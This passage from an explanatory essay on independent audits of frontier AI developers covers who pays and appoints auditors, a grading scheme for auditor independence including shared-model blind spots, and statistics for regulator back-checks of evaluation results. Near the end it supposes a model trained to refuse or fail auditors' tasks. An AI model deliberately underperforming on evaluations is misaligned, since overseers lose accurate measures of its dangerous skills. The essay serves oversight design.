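The last design lets developers choose and pay their auditors but adds a supervisor. Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, with the government giving final approval to its standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse. That board decides who may audit public companies, and it investigates and fines auditors. Congress still let companies choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of making companies change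 auditors regularly, according to Duflo and colleagues, but the law did not require it.

Supervision would fit the laws legislators are already passing. From January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries. According to MINT Lab, the developer still commissions the audit, so the law will give auditors many more paying clients, and those clients will be free to choose their auditor.

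Insurers could also pay the auditor, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. This incentive extends only to the limit of the policy. An insurer that would pay at most $1 billion for an accident has no financial reason to care whether the damage would be $2 billion or $200 billion, and the largest accidents concern a safety regulator most. Brundage and colleagues do not endorse any payment model, since there is so little evidence about the alternatives.

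These designs can be combined, as in the Gujarat reform, which used random assignment, pooled payment and outside checks. For AI, the most urgent change is probably to stop developers from choosing and dismissing their auditors. Even an unpaid auditor has something to lose if the developer can dismiss it. Developers can still fund the audits if they have no say in who receives the money.

### Auditors that share the client's model

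An auditor that takes no money from a developer can still depend on the developer's technology. Auditors increasingly use AI to read records that are too long for people, as METR did at OpenAI. If the auditor's AI has the same blind spots as the system under examination, it will tend to miss the same faults.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading independence instead of declaring it. Their scheme, published in September 2026, gives every audit three grades from 0 to 3:

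| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What its AI shares with the client's | What the evidence consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The client reviews itself | The same model, tools and safeguards | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different version of the model | Ordinary logs, which the operator could alter |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the client pays | At most a cloud provider | Signed logs with an outside witness, so later changes show |
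| 3 | A third party appoints and pays it, and it has enforceable access | No trained component | Records from attested hardware, which are hard to invent |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an auditor appointed by a regulator would still score 0 if it used the client's model to read the client's own account of events. The second grade cannot exceed 1 if either side will not disclose which model it uses. A named person has to sign the opinion, regardless of what the AI contributed.

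METR's Hugging Face investigation shows why the scheme considers more than payment. METR took no payment, but it worked from transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and it analysed most of them with an OpenAI model from the group that had taken part in the attack. On a strict reading of the scheme, findings that people did not check would score no more than 1 overall. METR disclosed all of this, but a reader who knew only that it had refused payment would have overestimated its independence. The scheme's first scale has no obvious grade for METR, because the client does not pay it but no third party has given it enforceable access.

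The case against sharing a model rests on a formula. If two reviewers each miss a share p of faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss a given fault is p² + ρp(1 − p). If p is 10% and there are 1,000 faults, the client's own system misses 100. An auditor whose misses are uncorrelated with the client's would miss ten of those, and one whose misses are perfectly correlated would miss all 100.

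Real AI systems fall in between. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which the auditor would miss 49 of the 100 faults. If the auditor uses the client's own model family, they assume that the shared model cannot detect 90 of the 100 faults, so running more copies of it would not catch those 90.

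These numbers follow from assumptions and do not measure any actual audit. The study of judges concerned marks for written answers, not audits, and Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the 90% figure themselves. They also chose the chance that an auditor reports a fault it has found: 60% for an internal team, 90% for an outside firm paid by the client, and 100% for an auditor appointed by a third party. Under these assumptions, an outside firm using the client's model reports about 9% of the faults that the client's system missed, while an internal team with unrelated technology and well-protected records reports at least 52%.

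Figures from Gujarat would change the comparison. Auditors paid by the factories there reported about 35% as many violations as the back-checks found, while auditors under the new system reported about 86%. Suppose an auditor has unrelated technology and finds 86% of what the client missed. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, moving from client payment to outside appointment raises the share that reaches the regulator from 77% to 86%. With the Gujarat rates, it would rise from 30% to 74%. Pollution auditors who skip their readings may be a poor guide to AI auditors, but these figures come from real audits and suggest that the model understates the effect of payment.

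The overall grade can also mislead. An internal team with top marks on the other two scales gets a 1 overall and would fail the proposed minimum for high-risk systems, even though it detects more in the model than an audit that scores 2 on all three scales. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this and want auditors to publish all three grades.

If an auditor used a different model, such as one run by Anthropic or Google, to examine OpenAI's confidential records, it would be passing them to a competitor. It could instead run an openly available model on its own computers, but that model might be less capable than the system being examined. For the most important findings, the auditor could avoid both problems by using a fixed program or having a person reread a sample.

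### When the regulator finds 58%

All five designs need someone to repeat part of the auditor's work. Suppose the auditor reports that a model solved 180 of 400 tasks, or 45%, and the regulator then runs 100 comparable tasks of its own, of which the model solves 58.

The gap is 13 percentage points, about 2.4 times its standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55/400 + 0.58 × 0.42/100), or about 5.5 points. If the model had the same true success rate on both sets, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time. The two results therefore probably differ for some reason other than luck, but the 95% interval for the gap runs from 2 to 24 points, so the difference could be small or very large.

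It is less clear that the model is over the 50% threshold, because the regulator ran only 100 tasks and its interval runs from 48 to 68%. The sensible next step is a larger test. If the regulator ran 300 more tasks and the overall result stayed at 58%, the interval would narrow to 53 to 63%, and the model would be clearly over the threshold.

Even if the gap between the auditor's result and the regulator's were certain, it would not show that the auditor had cheated. The regulator may have written easier tasks, given the model better tools or allowed it more time. The auditor may have marked borderline answers strictly. The developer may have given the two of them different versions of the model, or trained it to refuse the auditor's tasks after seeing them in an earlier test. In Gujarat, the colleges could check an auditor's reading by putting a gauge in the same chimney, but no equivalent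 gauge exists for dangerous skills.

The regulator can narrow down the cause with further checks:

- It can compare the hashes of the two models. If they differ, the two tests may have measured different things.
- It can have someone who does not know the original marks re-mark the auditor's 400 saved answers. If the score rises from 45% to nearly 58%, the marking explains the gap.
- It can run a sample of the auditor's tasks with its own tools. If the model now solves about 58% of them, the auditor's tools or time limits held it back.
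- If the model still solves only 45% of the auditor's tasks under the regulator's conditions, those tasks are either harder or ones that the model has learned to fail. New tasks written to the auditor's specification would help to tell which.

None of these checks reveals the auditor's motive. An auditor that stopped testing early to please a client leaves the same evidence as one that ran out of time.

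A pattern across several audits is more informative than a single gap. A regulator that back-checked 20 honest audits would have about a 17% chance of finding at least one gap this large in the developer's favour by luck alone. If an auditor's scores were lower than the regulator's in all eight audits checked, luck would be a much less likely explanation, even if each gap was small. For the same reason, a bonus like Gujarat's would mostly reward luck if it were based on two or three back-checks of 100 tasks each.

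Small back-checks also often miss misreporting. Suppose an auditor reports 45% for a model whose true rate is 52%, and the regulator investigates any gap of more than 1.96 standard errors. A back-check of 100 tasks would trigger an investigation only about a quarter of the time, and one of 400 tasks about half the time. If the regulator checked one audit in five, as in Gujarat, the smaller test would catch this auditor about 5% of the time, far below the 19% needed for deterrence in the repeat-business example. But checking every audit would be more practical for frontier models, which only a handful of companies release, than for the roughly 20,000 plants Gujarat's board was responsible for. Doing so would raise the chance of catching the auditor to about 24%, even with only 100 tasks per check.
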